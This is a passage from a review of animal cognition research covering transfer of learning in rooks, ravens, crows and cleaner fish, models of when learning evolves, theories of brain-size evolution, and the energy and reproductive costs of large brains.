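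These birds are important because an inborn tendency to use tools can't easily explain their success, as it might for New Caledonian crows. *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot* adds that habitual tool users do not so far seem to understand physical problems better than other species. Vervet monkeys, for example, outperformed chimpanzees on a trap-table. But a task can be unlike anything a species does in the wild and still resemble what the experimenters have just taught it, as with the rooks' hook-making.

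Of the seven rooks, one may have understood the traps, but the other six passed a new version only when it looked enough like the old one. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026) may therefore read too much into the rooks' success when they write, in *Development of cognition in corvids*, that rooks "appear to understand the underlying causal mechanisms" of tools.

### Ravens, pictures and abstract rules

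Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, tested eight hand-raised ravens on a broad set of tasks adapted from ones previously given to apes and children. They tested the birds at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, though one dropped out in the second round. The ravens tracked food under moving cups, chose between amounts, used a rattling noise to work out which cup was full, and followed a person's gaze. They did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans with quantities and with judging what a person was trying to do. They were slightly worse at cause and effect and at communication, and clearly worse at spatial tasks. Pika and colleagues take these results as support for general intelligence in ravens.

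These tests don't measure transfer, however, because the researchers didn't teach one task and then test another. A raven with several separate skills could get the same scores. The ravens also didn't improve over the year, although they met the same kinds of problem four times. The claim that the gap between ravens and apes varied by area rests on a p-value of 0.059, which the paper calls significant although it is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The gap in spatial tasks is more convincing on its own.

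That gap is odd, because ravens hide food and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food. Watching a person shuffle cups may also have little in common with remembering one's own hiding places, though psychologists call both spatial. In a similar set of tests, four parrot species scored at about chance in every area. The ravens worked with the two people who had raised them, but the parrots worked with people who had not raised them, so part of the difference may come from how comfortable the birds were.

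Researchers may also choose tasks that suit each bird. Balakhonov and Rose note that New Caledonian crows get tool problems and scrub jays get food-hiding problems, so success could reflect specialised adaptations. Tests with arbitrary pictures are less open to this objection. In one, an animal learns to respond one way if two pictures are the same and another way if they differ, and then has to do this with pictures it has never seen. In 2017 Anthony Wright and colleagues reported that magpies, which belong to the crow family, partly succeeded with new pictures after training with only eight, and did better than monkeys and pigeons after the same training. After training with 128 pictures, the magpies were as accurate with new pictures as with familiar ones.

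This result bears directly on the argument for broad transfer, because more varied training helped the magpies apply the same rule to new pictures. But the test pictures appeared in the same task as the training, so the result does not show that variety makes an animal better at other kinds of problem.

An experiment by Anna Smirnova and colleagues comes closer to far transfer. Two hooded crows learned to choose the card that matched a sample in colour, shape or number. Without further training, they then matched relations, which is a simple form of analogy. If the sample showed two identical items, they tended to choose a card that also showed two identical items, even though these differed from the sample's. However, identical pairs look more uniform than mixed ones, so the crows could have been matching uniformity instead. The experiment also used only two birds.

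Pigeons can apply a matching rule to new material too, though less readily. Zentall describes some evidence that pigeons trained to match shapes could then match colours. Pigeons are wary of unfamiliar things, so a drop in accuracy on new material may reflect fear as well as failure to understand. One experiment avoided this problem by using only familiar colours in new combinations. Some of the birds had learned to choose the colour that did *not* match a sample. Replacing that colour hardly affected their accuracy, but replacing the matching one lowered it a good deal. These birds had apparently been finding the matching colour and avoiding it, which means they recognised sameness even though choosing the match earned no reward.

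### Planning ravens, rolling balls and hungry fish

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens could plan for events outside their natural way of life. Five ravens learned that a certain stone would open a box of food. Later, with the box out of sight, the birds usually chose the stone from a tray of objects and used it when the box came back. They also saved a token they could trade for food. Wild ravens don't trade or habitually use tools, but they hide food for later, so planning itself may not have been new to them.

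Bumblebees showed some flexibility in an even less natural task. Olli Loukola and colleagues, also in 2017, trained bees to move a ball to a marked place for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls. When their turn came, they improved on the demonstration by usually moving the nearest ball, even when it was a different colour. However, the new situation was very similar to the one they had watched, so this was near transfer.

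For cleaner fish, a task's resemblance to natural life seems to matter a great deal. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, explain that a cleaner should rid a visiting fish of parasites before it serves a resident one, because the visitor will leave if it has to wait and the resident will stay. Experimenters can imitate this with two plates of food, removing one of them unless the animal eats from it first. The best strategy is to eat from that plate first and then from the other.

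In 2012 Lucie Salwiczek and colleagues found that adult cleaner fish learned this task quickly, while most of the capuchins, chimpanzees and orangutans they tested were still no better than chance after 100 tries. Young cleaners did not learn it as the adults did, so the adults' success probably depended on experience with real clients and not just on inborn preferences. The fish applied a solution from the reef to a pair of plates, but the experimenters had designed the plates to resemble the reef, so the result does not show that cleaner fish are generally cleverer than chimpanzees.

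### What simple learning can explain

In 2018 Johan Lind argued that ravens could pass the planning tests without planning. The stone had led to food so often during training that it might have become attractive in itself, so a raven would pick it up whether or not it was thinking about the box. Lind simulated a learner that used only associations of this kind, and its choices resembled those of the ravens.

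Lotem and Halpern extend this approach to flexible behaviour in general. They suggest that evolution mainly adjusts the settings of simple learning, such as how quickly a memory strengthens and fades, and how strong it must be to become permanent. In their example, each sighting of something adds 1 to the strength of a memory, which loses 0.1 a minute and becomes permanent at 4. If an animal sees the thing every five minutes, the memory gains a net 0.5 each time and becomes permanent in about half an hour. If it sees the thing once an hour, the memory fades completely between sightings. Animals with the same learning rule can therefore differ in what they remember, depending on the settings and on how often they see things.

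The settings also control chunking, the joining of several elements into a single unit. There are too many possible chunks for an animal to store all of them. With *n* elements, the number of combinations of two or more is

$$2^n-1-n$$

which is already 1,048,555 for 20 elements. An animal has to keep the useful combinations and let the rest fade. A cleaner fish needs to learn that serving a visitor and then a resident earns two meals. But sometimes a new visitor arrives after the first has left, so serving the resident first also happens to earn two meals. A fish that forms chunks too quickly will learn from these accidents and serve its clients in the wrong order.

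Slower chunking can also help an animal to transfer what it knows. Suppose an animal has reached food by the route A, B, C, and another time by X, B, Z. If it stores the steps separately, it can combine them into a new route, A, B, Z, when C no longer leads to food, which it can't do if it stores each route as one chunk. In Lotem and Halpern's simulations of problems like this, large chunks made the behaviour rigid. They acknowledge that a theory as broad as theirs is unlikely to be quite right.

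Some animal behaviour is hard to explain by the simplest kind of association. Lotem and Halpern describe house sparrows that learned how the colour of sand related to the chance of finding food, the amount of food and the time needed to get it. When the food was hidden, the sparrows took all three into account. When they could see it, they considered only the time, which makes sense because they already knew the rest. A fixed preference for one colour would not produce this change. In one ape study that Martin-Ordas and colleagues review, three of ten apes solved a trap-tube, and their behaviour with the inverted tube showed that they were not just using the trap's position as a cue.

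But Lotem and Halpern's richer version, which stores sequences of events and lets the animal look ahead from where it is, can explain the sparrows' behavior. Even if their theory is right about the mechanism, an animal that combines old associations into a useful new route has still transferred what it learned, with or without a separate faculty of reasoning. The more serious problem is that a model with adjustable settings can fit many results after the fact. The theory would be more convincing if researchers measured how quickly an animal forms chunks and then correctly predicted how well it would cope with a new problem.

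### How much a few animals can show

Most of these experiments used very few animals. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues examined 28 papers that each combined the results of many studies on learning, memory or decision-making in animals. They estimated that the studies' average statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, was 17%, and that it fell to 9% after correcting for positive results being more likely to get published. The corrected figure is 15% in ecology and evolution and 36% in psychology.

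With such low power, a study will usually find a significant result only if chance has made the effect look bigger than it is. After the correction, Mizuno and colleagues estimate that significant results are on average almost eight times as large as the true effect, and that about 10% of them point in the wrong direction. Combining studies helps, but 18 of the 31 combined results that were significant at first were no longer significant after the correction.

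Researchers often judge each animal in a transfer experiment separately over many tries, so these averages don't apply directly. But such experiments can still easily miss a partial ability. Suppose a bird chooses between two options 20 times and passes if it gets at least 15 right. A bird that guesses will pass about 2% of the time. A bird that has partly learned the principle, and chooses correctly 70% of the time, will pass only 42% of the time. Three birds like that would all fail about one time in five, so three rooks failing a transfer test doesn't show that rooks can't transfer what they learned.

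One rook solved both of the hardest versions, and she probably did learn something more abstract than the others. Under the invented rule above, if all seven birds were guessing, the chance that at least one would pass a particular test is about 14%, but the chance that at least one would pass both is only about 0.3%. Still, one bird is little evidence of how common such learning is among rooks.

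Researchers often overstate animals' failures. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 84% of paper titles that reported a non-significant result presented it as "no effect". This matters for both arguments about AI, since one relies on animals that succeeded and the other on animals that failed.

### Near, far and familiar

How far a solution transfers depends on how much the new problem differs from what the animal has learned. The table gives a rough judgement of this difference and, separately, of how much the problem differs from anything the species evolved to handle.

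| Case | Distance from earlier learning | Likeness to the species' natural problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys choosing between new objects | near | low |
| Most rooks with a changed trap-tube | near | low |
| Bumblebees choosing a closer ball | near | low |
| Magpies comparing new pictures | near | low |
| New Caledonian crows moving from tube to table | between near and far | high |
| Hooded crows matching relations | fairly far | low |
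| Adult cleaner fish choosing plates | fairly far in appearance, near in structure | high |

Near transfer is common, even when the problem doesn't resemble those in the animal's natural life. This counts against the idea that animals have only a fixed set of inborn solutions. Far transfer is much rarer. The best cases involve a few birds, and in each case the old and new problems still had much in common. Resemblance to natural problems seems to help most with learning the first solution, as with the cleaner fish. It may also have helped the New Caledonian crows see what a tube and a table have in common, though the hooded crows' results suggest that it isn't always necessary.

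The argument for broad transfer requires learning to carry over to much less similar problems than these. Learning about traps would have to make an animal better at something like judging quantities or following a gaze, and none of these experiments tested that. A study of pet dogs, *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving*, looked for a smaller effect. The dogs' long experience with objects did not seem to help them even with other problems involving objects.

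## Ecological and social conditions that favour flexible behaviour

All the animals in these transfer tests could learn, but learning isn't always better than an inborn response. An animal born with the right response uses it correctly the first time, while a learner loses time and makes mistakes. Suppose that acting correctly is worth *b* to an animal. A learner does so with probability *q*, an animal with a fixed inherited response does so with probability *p*, and learning costs *c*, mostly in energy, time and lost offspring. Natural selection then favours learning when

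$$b(q-p)>c$$

Suppose a correct action is worth *b* = 10, a learner acts correctly with probability *q* = 0.85, and learning subtracts *c* = 1 from the total benefit. If the fixed response is right 60% of the time, learning adds 2.5 before subtracting *c*, for a net gain of 1.5. If the fixed response is right 80% of the time, learning adds only 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5, even though the learner still makes fewer mistakes. If a correct action were worth 2 instead of 10, learning would produce a net loss in both cases.

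### Change, predictability and variety

A fixed response reflects what worked for an animal's ancestors, so *p* falls when conditions change from one generation to the next. A learner relies on what worked earlier in its own life, so *q* falls when conditions change too quickly within a lifetime. According to *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994), the biologist David Stephens combined these points in 1991 and concluded that natural selection favours learning when events change between generations but are regular within one.

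A hypothetical insect lives for one summer and feeds on berries. If a certain berry is poisonous in some summers and safe in others, the insect gains by tasting it once and remembering the result. If the berry is always poisonous, an inborn dislike is safer and takes fewer resources. If the berry changes from day to day, neither memory nor instinct is much use.

This is hard to test by comparing living species. Such comparisons depend on assumptions about the past that researchers often can't check, according to *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019). The alternative is to control the environment and let a short-lived animal evolve in it, which Dunlap and Stephens (2009) did with fruit flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. According to Dunlap's thesis, *Change and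 reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the experiment ran for 30 generations and varied how reliable a fly's experience was (roughly *q*) and how far the best action stayed the same (roughly *p*). Whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on both variables together. The inequality predicts this, because even very reliable experience adds little when the inherited response is already right.

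Reliable information can also benefit an animal within its own lifetime. *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* reports an experiment in which female seed beetles searched for uninfested seeds. Females with a reliable cue found the seeds faster, improved more over five runs and laid more eggs than those with an unreliable cue or no cue.

Change between generations may not be necessary for learning to evolve, though. *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2016) models an animal that faces the same challenges as its parents but has too little memory to hold a response to each one. Each place in its memory can hold either a permanent inborn response or a learned one that it later forgets. The animal meets the challenges in batches, so it only has to deal with a few at a time.

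An invented example shows how the model works. An animal has ten places in memory. An inborn response scores 1, a learned response 0.9 and a guess 0.5. Challenges come in long-lasting batches of five, and the animal forgets any challenge it hasn't met in its last ten encounters. If the world contains only ten challenges, ten inborn responses cover them all and the animal always scores 1. If there are a thousand, the inborn responses cover only 1% of them and the animal has to guess at the rest, averaging about 0.505. An animal that uses all ten places for learning remembers the current challenge about 89% of the time ($1-0.8^{10}$) and averages about 0.86, however many challenges the world contains.

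This only partly supports the third premise of the argument for broad transfer, that varied and changing problems favour general solutions. Variety favours learning in the model, but Dridi and Lehmann assume that the animal can learn to handle every challenge equally well, so the model can't explain why a learning mechanism would become that general. In the model, nothing the animal learns about one challenge helps it with another.

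### Whether selection for learning makes it general

Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* provides some direct evidence on this from fly populations that his laboratory bred for one narrow skill. Flies could lay their eggs on food made with orange or pineapple juice, one of which contained bitter quinine. Three hours later they had the same choice without the quinine, and the researchers bred the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had not been bitter. The good flavour alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for orange would not have helped for long. The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but all of the selected populations did within about two dozen generations.

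The researchers then tested the selected flies on a task they had not been bred for. A machine shook a tube violently while one odour flowed through it, and a second odour followed without shaking. When the flies later chose between the odours in a T-shaped maze, the selected populations avoided the odour paired with shaking better than unselected flies did. They also remembered it better a day later, although breeding had required them to remember for only a few hours. Selection on one task had improved learning on another that involved a different behaviour and punishment.

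Both tasks, however, involved linking a smell to something unpleasant. In another of Dunlap's experiments, the researchers made either smells or colours a reliable guide, and after 40 generations the flies learned better about whichever kind of cue had been reliable. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, conclude that such "prepared" learning, a readiness to learn some things more easily than others, depends on how reliable and how frequent the relevant events are. The *Heliconius* butterflies described earlier fit this pattern, since they have better visual memory but are no better at learning smells. Selection for learning on one task can evidently improve learning on others that share a sense and a kind of outcome, without improving other kinds of learning.

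### Social life and diet

To study why apes and crows became so much more flexible than most animals, biologists usually compare many species, using brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. According to the social brain hypothesis, large brains evolved to handle the demands of group life, such as cooperating, competing and keeping track of relationships.

Dunbar and Shultz (2017) defend this view in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*. They call the relationship between brain size and group size remarkably robust in primates, but say it does not hold in other mammals or in birds, where species that form lasting pairs tend to have larger brains. They therefore think the difficulty lies in maintaining close bonds and coordinating with others, not just in having many neighbours. An older version of the hypothesis emphasised outwitting rivals, and primates with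 a relatively large neocortex do deceive one another more often. But animals could exploit one another just as well in a loose herd, and herding hoofed animals have not become large-brained or especially deceptive.

The link between social life and brain size is less consistent in other groups of animals. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which an apparent link in carnivores came only from the dog family, and in which solitary African mole-rats had larger brains and more neurons than social ones. Solitary reptiles also had larger brains than social reptiles. A recent analysis of many studies did find that more social animals tend to do better cognitively, but nearly all of its evidence came from mammals and birds.

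The main rival explanation is food. Fruit is harder to find than leaves because it ripens at different times and places, and it contains more energy. According to Basava and colleagues, DeCasien and colleagues (2017) found that a fruit-based diet predicted brain size in primates better than group size did, and found no support for the social brain hypothesis. But Dunbar and Shultz cite analyses across mammals in which the effect of fruit disappears after researchers account for group size. Such conflicts are likely when the two predictors are related. Living in a large group takes more energy, so a species may need a richer diet to do it. Which factor appears to explain brain size may then depend on the species and data analysed.

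Even a firm link between eating fruit and brain size could be explained in two ways. Finding fruit might require a good memory, or fruit might supply the energy for a brain that evolved for some other reason. Dunbar and Shultz prefer the second explanation. They also note that most primate species show no inventive ways of getting food while a few show many, so inventiveness can't easily explain why brain size varies gradually across primates. The only direct evidence they found that better foraging decisions lead to more offspring comes from six female baboons. Those that ate closest to an ideal diet as yearlings lived longer and had more young. The sample is very small, and a yearling could eat well simply because its mother had access to good food.

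### Surviving change and learning from others

The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that large brains help animals survive new or unpredictable conditions, for instance by finding new food when the usual kind runs out. A large brain takes a long time to grow, but the animal compensates by living longer. Large-brained mammals, birds and amphibians tend to live longer, according to the studies that Basava and colleagues review, although a recent analysis of whales and dolphins found the reverse.

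Burkart and colleagues doubted that this was a full explanation. They thought a species must already have a slow, fairly safe life before a large brain can evolve, since an animal that predators will probably eat soon gains little from years of development. Defenders of the cognitive buffer hypothesis pointed to the octopus in response. Most octopuses live alone, have many predators, die young and produce thousands of offspring, few of which survive. Yet they have some of the largest brains among invertebrates, explore their surroundings, use tools, play and recognise individual people.

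The octopus is a good counterexample to the claim that large brains require a slow and safe life. It supports the hypothesis it was meant to defend less well, because octopuses are short-lived and that hypothesis relies partly on a long life to offset the resources a large brain needs. Basava and colleagues make this point about cephalopods in general. The octopus is still compatible with the simpler idea that unpredictable conditions favour flexible behaviour, but that idea needs another explanation of how a short-lived animal offsets those resources.

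The same defenders cited experiments in simulated evolution. Programs that breed and select simulated agents usually produce only a few task-specific skills in each agent. In 2016 Stanton and Clune instead rewarded agents for showing as many different behaviours as possible during their lives, and gave them a signal indicating which behaviours would be new. These agents explored, learned many skills and kept the old ones. But Stanton and Clune rewarded variety directly, whereas natural selection favours it only when it leads to more offspring.

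Learning from others might also make animals better at solving problems alone. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, young animals in sociable species have many chances to pick up skills, so selection improves their ability to learn. Because learning from others shares mechanisms with learning alone, both should improve. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* with 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean orangutans from nine European zoos. The two species separated about a million years ago, and the Sumatrans are more sociable in the wild. All the animals were born in zoos and raised by their mothers in similar conditions. Each did four to seven tasks, including a version of the trap-tube.

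The odds that a Sumatran would solve a task were more than six times those for a Bornean, so if a Bornean had an even chance of success, a Sumatran's chance would be about 87%. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error is compatible with odds from about 1.6 to 29 times as high. The Sumatrans explored more gently and opened fewer containers of the wrong colour after the reward had moved, so their advantage may have come partly from caution and self-control.

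A study of two species provides only one comparison, however many animals take part. Sumatran and Bornean orangutans may differ in many ways unrelated to culture. One Bornean subspecies has a brain about 14% smaller than the Sumatrans', and the zoos did not record which subspecies their animals belonged to. Dunbar and Shultz add that nobody has shown animals learn more efficiently when they have more individuals to copy. The octopus is also a problem for this hypothesis, because it learns almost everything alone.

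### Two routes to a large brain

Basava and colleagues tested a model that can apply to both orangutans and octopuses. Michael Muthukrishna, a member of the team, had developed it with other researchers to explain how culture shapes brains. Its assumptions are that larger brains need more energy but can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps an animal survive or have more offspring. The simulated animals differ in brain size, how much they know, and how much they learn from others rather than on their own.

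On the social route, animals copy one another accurately enough that copying works better than learning alone. Knowledge then builds up in the group, which favours larger brains and a longer youth in which to learn. In a very narrow range of conditions, these changes reinforce one another until the species depends on culture much as humans do. The solitary route can evolve under a much wider range of conditions. Animals learn by trial and error, and they evolve larger brains as long as what they learn brings in enough extra food. Larger groups don't help them, and they can't sustain a long youth because they have no shared knowledge to absorb. For these animals, the model therefore predicts larger brains in rich, complex habitats and a weak, absent or negative link between brain size and social life.

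Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a good group for testing the solitary route. Many die after breeding once, give their young little or no care and sometimes eat one another. The researchers publicly recorded their predictions before the analysis. They then searched 3,933 papers and collected data on all 79 species with comparable measurements of adult brains. The analysis controlled for body size, how closely the species were related and how much scientists had studied each one.

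Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those in open water, by 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The 95% credible interval was 0.08 to 1.07 (given the model and the data, the true value has a 95% probability of falling in this range). For comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in body length went with an increase of about 0.75 standard deviations in brain size. Brains were also larger in species that range into shallower water, and deep-sea species had notably small brains. Shallow water and the seafloor generally have more food and a greater variety of other species than the deep sea and open water.

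Cephalopod species that live in schools did not have larger brains. The estimate was −0.26, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.17, which makes a strong positive link unlikely but a weak one possible. The result was almost the same among squid and cuttlefish alone, so it wasn't simply due to large-brained, solitary octopuses. Eleven species that tolerate company without forming schools had somewhat larger brains, although the interval for that estimate also just included zero.

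The social result is evidence against the idea that large brains always need a social cause. It supports the model less strongly, because a prediction of "weak, absent or negative" is hard to get wrong. The prediction of a shorter youth would have separated the two routes better, but the data on age at maturity were too patchy for a firm answer. The researchers had also planned to use the complexity of each species' behaviour but decided that the records were too sparse. Basava and colleagues acknowledge that the habitat results do not establish what caused what. Rich habitats may select for large brains, or large brains may allow animals to move into rich habitats.

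The study's measure of body size could also exaggerate the effect of habitat. It uses the length of the mantle, the part of the body behind the head. An octopus carries much of its weight in its arms, so mantle length makes its body seem smaller than it is and its brain relatively larger, and most octopuses live on the seafloor. Allowing for how species are related should remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all of it.

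### What these conditions have in common

The inequality helps explain why all these accounts have some support. Rivals and partners change their behaviour, and fruit ripens in different places, so a fixed response would often be wrong and *p* is low. Copying a skilled adult raises *q* and spares the learner some harmful mistakes. A habitat full of food makes *b* larger, because an animal that works out how to open a new kind of shell gets a good meal. The accounts mostly describe different conditions that make learning worthwhile, and one species may benefit from several of them.

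Group living and a long life can't be general requirements for flexible behaviour, since octopuses have neither. Every account requires that the animal can get useful information and that acting on it brings enough benefit to make up for the energy the brain uses. Even in a varied environment, an animal will do better with a few inborn rules if experience is unreliable or better decisions gain it almost nothing. Varied training data may be the nearest counterpart in AI to a complex habitat, but by this reasoning the variety would matter only if training also rewarded using what the varied cases had in common.

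Sceptics are therefore right that flexible behaviour needs particular pressures and benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. But the resulting behaviour can still be general. The flies that evolved to remember bitter fruit juice also became better at avoiding a shaking tube, and the Sumatran orangutans did better on zoo puzzles that no wild orangutan had ever faced.

### Brain size as a measure of ability

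Most of the evidence for these explanations concerns brain size rather than what animals can do. MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested whether the two are related by comparing mammal and bird species on experimental measures of self-control, the ability to hold back an unhelpful first reaction. According to Basava and colleagues' summary, species with larger brains in absolute terms had more self-control. Brain size relative to body size was not a strong predictor, and group size did not predict self-control.

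Many comparisons use relative brain size, meaning how far a brain exceeds the size expected for the animal's body, but a species can increase that figure by evolving a smaller body without any change in its brain. Absolute size is also a problematic measure, since a cow's brain is many times heavier than a crow's. The number and arrangement of neurons probably matter more across such different animals, and measuring an octopus's brain leaves out the neurons in its arms.

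Self-control is also not the same as general ability. In the cleaner fish tested by Aellen and colleagues, even the results of two self-control tests were inconsistent with each other. Forss and colleagues note that brain size differs more among great apes than between the two orangutan species, yet these differences do not consistently match the apes' results on tests of reasoning or quantity. Brain size is a reasonable rough guide for comparing many species with similarly built brains, such as primates, but a poor one for comparing apes with crows or octopuses, the comparison that matters most for convergence.

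Researchers can avoid the problem by testing individual animals and recording how long they live or how many young they have. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 such studies of 26 species. More than 70% of the 211 relationships between test results and survival or reproduction were not statistically significant. In most of the significant ones, faster learners and animals with more accurate memories survived or reproduced better. But if these studies had the 17% average statistical power that Mizuno and colleagues estimated for animal cognition research, about 83% of the results would have been non-significant even if every relationship were real.

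Madden and colleagues also found that a link was more likely when researchers measured general ability rather than a specific skill. This could mean that selection acts on general ability. However, measures of general ability usually combine several tests, so an unusually poor performance on one test affects the score less. That would make a link easier to detect even if selection acted on each skill separately.

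## The cost of general ability in energy, time and offspring

The learning inequality used a single number, *c*, for everything an animal gives up in order to learn. Much of *c* comes from the brain itself. An animal with more neurons has to find more food, and it often grows more slowly and has fewer young. If *c* is high enough, flexible behaviour could be rare even if it's easy to evolve.

### What a brain uses

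An adult human's brain is about 2% of the body's mass and uses nearly 20% of its oxygen, according to Szegedi, Douida and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*. Other mammals' brains use a much smaller share of the body's resting energy, according to figures in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The shares for children in the table come from Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, who used brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood.

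| | Brain's share of the body's resting energy |
|---|---|
| Most mammals | 3–4% |
| Monkeys and apes | about 8% |
| Human adults | 20–25% |
| Human newborns | 53% (boys), 60% (girls) |
| Human children at the peak | 66% (boys), 65% (girls) |

Kuzawa and colleagues found that the brain's share of the body's energy use rises after birth and peaks in childhood, when the brain takes about 43% of the energy a child needs in a day. An older estimate had the share falling from 87% in newborns to 44% at age five. Children's bodies grow most slowly when the share peaks, and growth speeds up again as it falls. This suggests that children stay small and dependent for years partly because their brains need so much energy. It isn't proof, because many other things also change as a child grows.

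*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that a brain's total energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and that a human brain has about ten times as many neurons as one would expect in a rodent brain of the same size. By that account, human neurons use an ordinary amount of energy, but there are very many of them. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that an ape living on raw food can't support both a very large body and a very large number of neurons, because it has only so many hours a day to eat.

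### Savings elsewhere in the body

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that a smaller gut made up for the energy used by humans' larger brain. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and an animal on a richer diet can manage with a smaller one. Their evidence came from 18 species of monkeys and apes, in which larger brains went with lighter guts.

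Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared the brains and organs of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and rejected the hypothesis both for mammals as a whole and for primates. They did find that species with larger brains carried less fat, which Potts (2011), in *Big brains explained*, calls the typical trade-off in mammals. Fat and intelligence may be alternative ways to get through a lean season, since an animal can either live off its reserves or work out where to find other food. But humans have both large brains and more body fat than any other ape, so this trade-off doesn't explain the human case.

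Aiello told Live Science, in *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, that there may be no single answer, and that a smaller gut, more body fat and the human way of walking could all have contributed. In *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024) scanned 70 women and estimated how investment in the brain affects investment in muscle and organs such as the liver. The estimate was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.13 to 0.23, which is too imprecise to distinguish a large trade-off from none at all. The team couldn't measure the gut, because it moves during a scan.

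### More food or fewer young

*How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (Isler and van Schaik, 2014) argues that a species can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less of it for other things, especially growth and reproduction. Among primates, differences in resting metabolism account for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size. Humans fit this pattern. After adjusting for body size and activity, people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, and about 820 more than orangutans, which is enough to fuel their larger brains.

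A brain also needs a steady supply of energy, because a shortage can damage it permanently. In all the main groups of primates that Isler and van Schaik examined, species whose energy intake varies more with the seasons have smaller brains.

Large-brained species put less energy into reproduction through slower growth of their young in mammals that usually bear one well-developed infant at a time, and through smaller litters in mammals that bear litters of helpless young. Isler and van Schaik found that longer lives only partly make up for this, so the fastest rate at which a population can grow falls as brain size rises. Beyond some point, which they call the "gray ceiling", a species breeds too slowly to recover from disasters. For example, after losing half its members, a population that can grow by 20% a year recovers in about four years, while one that can grow by 2% a year needs 35.

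Isler and van Schaik also tested several factors together in non-human primates. Lifespan and the stability of the diet through the year explained 51.5% of the variation in relative brain size. Adding the size of newborns raised this to 79%, and adding group size and help with raising young raised it only to 82.5%. They conclude that most primates would benefit socially from a larger brain, and that the species with larger brains are those that can sustain them. They may be right, but the social factors entered the analysis last, so they could explain only the variation that the other factors had not. The role of lifespan is also hard to interpret, as Isler and van Schaik acknowledge, because a long life may make a large brain worthwhile or may result from having one.

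Their account also predicts that mothers can raise larger-brained offspring when other adults help to feed the young. Among land carnivores and rodents, species with more help do have larger brains. But among primates other than humans, species with helpers have more young and smaller brains than species without them. Isler and van Schaik suggest that this is because the helpers mostly carry infants instead of feeding them, and because much of a primate's brain growth happens before birth. This explanation is plausible, but they needed it only because the prediction had failed for these primates.

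### Breeding animals for brains and for learning

Breeding experiments can come closer than comparisons between species to establishing that a larger brain causes an animal to have fewer young. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported on guppies that they had bred for large or small brains relative to body size. According to Isler and van Schaik, the large-brained fish had smaller guts, as Aiello and Wheeler would have predicted, and the females produced fewer offspring. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation, the two kinds of fish differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and by 11.9% in number of neurons. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, and they did not make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently.

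The benefits to the guppies were less consistent. In the original experiment, large-brained females did better on a test of telling numbers apart. In the later one, with 96 seventh-generation females, brain size did not predict how they learned when the rewarded choice kept reversing. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello warned against extending the guppy result to other animals and hoped someone would repeat the experiment in mammals such as mice.

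The fruit flies that Kawecki's laboratory bred to remember bitter fruit juice died sooner than unselected flies. Females' lives were 15% shorter and males' 10% shorter. In good conditions, the two groups had the same body size, speed of development and early egg-laying. The shorter lifespan may hardly matter in nature, where few flies reach old age.

A more serious loss appeared in the larvae. In an experiment published in 2003, Frederic Mery and Kawecki took eggs from either unselected populations or populations bred for learning, put them in vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain, and provided so little food that fewer than half of the larvae survived. The unselected flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but the flies bred for learning made up only about 55% in theirs. The researchers also crossed separate populations and found that inbreeding did not explain the difference.

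The trade-off also works in reverse. Flies bred to survive on poor food learned worse as adults, and so did flies bred to age slowly. But the laboratory found no trade-off between improved learning and resistance to parasites that attack the larvae.

It isn't clear why flies that learn better do worse as larvae. The difference appears before the flies are old enough to lay eggs, so it can't come from time spent or mistakes made in choosing where to lay them. Some of the gene variants that improve learning apparently do harm elsewhere in the body, so the energy a brain uses may be only one drawback of better learning, and perhaps not the largest in a small insect.

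### Cheaper neurons in birds

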